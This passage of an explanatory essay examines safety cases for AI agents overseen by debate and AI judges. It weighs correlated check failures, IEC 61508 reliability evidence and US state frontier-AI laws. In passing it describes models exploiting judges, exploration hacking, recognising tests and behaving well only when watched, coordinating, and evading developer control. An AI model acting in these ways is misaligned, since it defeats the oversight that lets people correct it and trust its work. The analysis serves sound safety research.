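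Buhl and colleagues also give a version that measures lost value instead of counting bad actions. It adds the term ρε′T to the low-stakes regret bound, where ρ is the most value one decision can lose and T is the number of decisions. With ρ = 1 and ε′ = 0.1%, the term comes to 100,000 over 100 million decisions. Unlike the loss from learning, this loss stays the same share of the total however long the system runs.

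### Extending the case to high stakes

If a single action can be disastrous, Z is one and claim 4 is false for any system that makes mistakes. Claim 3 is also unsupported, because retraining would come too late. Buhl and colleagues say the low-stakes assumption probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems, and they suggest two ways to extend the safety case.

One option is to apply the same scrutiny before the agent acts. The agent would propose many candidate actions, and debate would help select one. Buhl and colleagues think this might be enough to repair claim 3, but would only partly repair claim 4. Selecting from many candidates also adds optimisation pressure, which favours any actions the judge overrates.

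The other is to get more out of the evidence for claims 1 and 2. A method that finds the circumstances in which a model would behave differently could expose exploration hacking and produce realistic tests of how the model will behave once deployed. Buhl and colleagues add that people may make fewer mistakes about serious matters, so the errors that remain could be mostly harmless. This is plausible when the danger is obvious, but less so in medicine, where a rare illness can be deadly and easy to miss. Buhl and colleagues are far from confident that either idea will work.

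### Repeated checks and shared mistakes

The sketch requires each paper from the data centre to pass several debates about whether it is sound before anyone uses it. If each debate misses 10% of bad papers and the misses are independent, all five of five debates will miss only one bad paper in 100,000. But if 1% of bad papers contain an error that always fools the judge, a thousand debates will still miss at least 1%. The same models argue every debate before the same judge, so the debates are likely to share mistakes.

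Engineers faced this problem long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examined a common proposal for making aircraft software safe, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system uses the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs and the program runs once a second. If the failures are independent, the chance that two versions fail together within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1%.

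Testing can't easily show that failures are independent. If two versions fail together on average once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing has a 92% chance of recording no joint failure. Engineers might then conclude that the versions are independent and greatly overestimate the system's reliability.

In the best-known experiment on joint failures, by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. Kohli's nine AI judges were worth about two independent votes, which suggests that AI judges also tend to fail together and that adding more of them helps less than their number implies. A safety case that multiplies the success rates of several checks therefore needs evidence about their joint failures. For very rare failures, that evidence is as hard to get as direct evidence about the whole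 system.

### How engineers match evidence to consequences

Industrial safety standards already require more assurance where more is at stake. The International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a chemical reactor when it overheats. Engineers estimate how much a safety function must reduce the risk, then assign the function one of four safety integrity levels. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives the permitted failure rates, and *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) calculates how much failure-free operation would show with 95% confidence that a system meets them.

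| Level | Failures allowed, per use | Clean uses needed | Failures allowed, per hour | Clean running time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in a million | 340 years |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

The rates per use apply to functions that act only when something goes wrong, and the hourly rates apply to functions in frequent or constant use. A training judge resembles the first kind, because it has something to stop only when the policy writes a bad answer. Its failure rate per use is therefore its false-positive rate, the share of bad answers it accepts. The judges in *Beyond Consensus* that rejected fewer than a quarter of faulty programs failed on more than 75% of them, so they would fall far short of even the lowest level.

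Ladkin and Littlewood warn that these sample sizes are valid only under strict conditions. The testers must detect every failure and raise no false alarms, and the software must receive exactly the same distribution of inputs in use as in the test. For example, some software has a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never appears in the test records but a new customer's system occasionally produces it, the software will fail there despite a perfect record. Training a policy on a judge's scores is worse than this accident, because it pushes the policy to produce whatever inputs the judge handles badly.

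People can also be wrong about what a system depends on. In one case that Ladkin and Littlewood describe, a developer had avoided using satellite navigation signals and assured the assessors that the software did not need them. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

Butler and Finelli show that testing the most critical systems takes impossibly long. If a flight-control system is allowed to fail in only one of a billion ten-hour flights, observing a single failure would take more than a million years on average with one test system, and 114 years with 10,000.

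Correcting errors as they appear does not solve this. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, programmers removed bugs from a program one at a time, and its failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% by the sixth stage. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Each remaining error takes longer to find than the last, which is a strong objection to relying on correction when rare errors can be disastrous.

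These periods are so long partly because flight software handles about ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day could meet the same standard after about 16 months of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. A medical model could produce test answers quickly, but a doctor would still have to judge each one. Butler and Finelli also note that deciding whether a software output is correct often takes longer than producing it.

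They conclude that engineers must either accept a lower standard of reliability or give up trying to demonstrate the higher one by experiment. For software, IEC 61508 largely gives up on the experimental demonstration. The software company itemis explains that the standard's failure rates apply to random hardware faults, whereas design errors have no meaningful probability. The standard therefore calls for stricter development methods at higher safety levels and highly recommends formal methods, such as mathematical proof, at the highest.

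The assessors must also be more independent at higher levels. According to Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, the requirement rises from an independent person to an independent department and then an independent organisation.

Ladkin and Littlewood are dissatisfied with this arrangement. They argue that software inherits a reliability requirement from the function it performs, and that developers should routinely show that it meets the requirement. They know of very few cases where anyone has done this.

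Good development methods would be weaker evidence for an AI judge than for conventional software. A company could document who labelled its data, how it kept old failures in the training set, and whether the final test was separate from the cases used to revise the judge. These are sensible precautions, but nobody has enough experience to say that a judge built this way will fail less than once in 10,000 cases.

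### Evidence other than more checks

The most useful addition would be evidence about the limits on what the agent can do. The data centre's isolation and the reset after each run depend on hardware and conventional software, so engineers can inspect them, attack them and sometimes prove properties of them without trusting a trained model. This evidence supports claim 4 by keeping Z high, and remains valid even if the judge is poor.

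Ladkin and Littlewood also mention work that combines a clean test record with evidence that a system has no faults. Suppose engineers have good grounds to be 90% sure that the reset mechanism is faultless, and it then works in 3,000 tests. Even on the least favourable assumption about how a faulty mechanism would behave, the chance of any failure in the next 3,000 uses is at most 2.6%, a limit that the clean tests alone would not justify.

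This approach works for a simple mechanism that could be perfect, but not for the judge, because nobody has grounds to be even 1% sure that a learned judge of medical advice never makes a mistake.

Buhl and colleagues suggest combining debate with other arguments about the agent. Researchers could give it tempting opportunities to misbehave, study models deliberately trained to misbehave, or examine what happens inside the network. If three arguments each had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be less than 1%. But a model that recognises tests might both behave well when tempted and argue honestly in trial debates, so one hidden fault could make two of the arguments wrong.

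### Where the three answers disagree with the case

People who think auditing must grow with optimisation pressure and stakes can accept the structure of this safety case, because the number of checks, 3N/Z, rises with the number of actions and the harm each can do. They have doubts about claims 2 and 3, because Buhl and colleagues keep retraining the agent with the same kind of reward, and several of the training experiments suggest that more training against an unchanged judge makes results worse. Supporting claim 3 therefore requires new human verdicts, unless claim 2 already holds when the agent exploits the judge as fully as it can.

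Those who think occasional checks are enough rely mainly on claims 3 and 4. The sketch only partly supports their position. In it, people review a small share of the agent's work, but debate and the simulated judge evaluate every action. Occasional human checks are enough only if the judge stays accurate between them, so this position also depends on claim 2.

The pessimists reject claim 2 for any system that surpasses its evaluators, because they think human verdicts on that system's work contain errors that nobody can bound. Yudkowsky's prediction that advanced systems would coordinate counts against the assumption that the simulated judge's output faithfully reflects human views. He would also reject claim 4, because he expects a sufficiently capable system to need very few actions to cause a disaster.

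Buhl and colleagues partly agree with the pessimists. Their sketch assumes a system that is only slightly superhuman, and they offer no safety case for one that is far beyond people. The two sides mainly disagree about whether a slightly superhuman system, under careful restrictions, could do the research needed to make a far more capable one safe. According to the optimistic induction argument, it could, and the sketch shows how much evidence even the first step of that argument would need.

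### What the law requires

Three American states have passed laws on the safety of the most advanced models. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York passed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Legislature). The governor signed its final amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

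The heaviest duties in California's and New York's AI laws apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. In New York, fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

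Only Illinois requires independent audits, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The annual audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. The law firm Skadden writes in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the auditor checks whether the company complies with the law and assesses its internal controls.

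An official pre-enactment version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the company and bars the company from making payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must describe the methods used and any material departures from the requirements. The company must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

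The framework, reporting and audit duties in these laws do not mention reward models or other training judges, and they set no acceptable error rate or minimum number of human checks. They can still apply to judges indirectly, because all three laws require companies to describe how they manage the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. If a company's framework says that doctors or other experts check its judge every week, the company has to keep that promise, and from 2028 an auditor in Illinois can check whether it has. But the auditor assesses compliance, so a company that promises and carries out 30 checks a week could pass even if it needs 300,000.

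The laws also define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. If a judge slowly taught a medical model to give bad advice that harmed patients one at a time, the harm would usually fall outside this definition. A model deceiving its judge in training could count as a critical safety incident, but only if the model used the deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.
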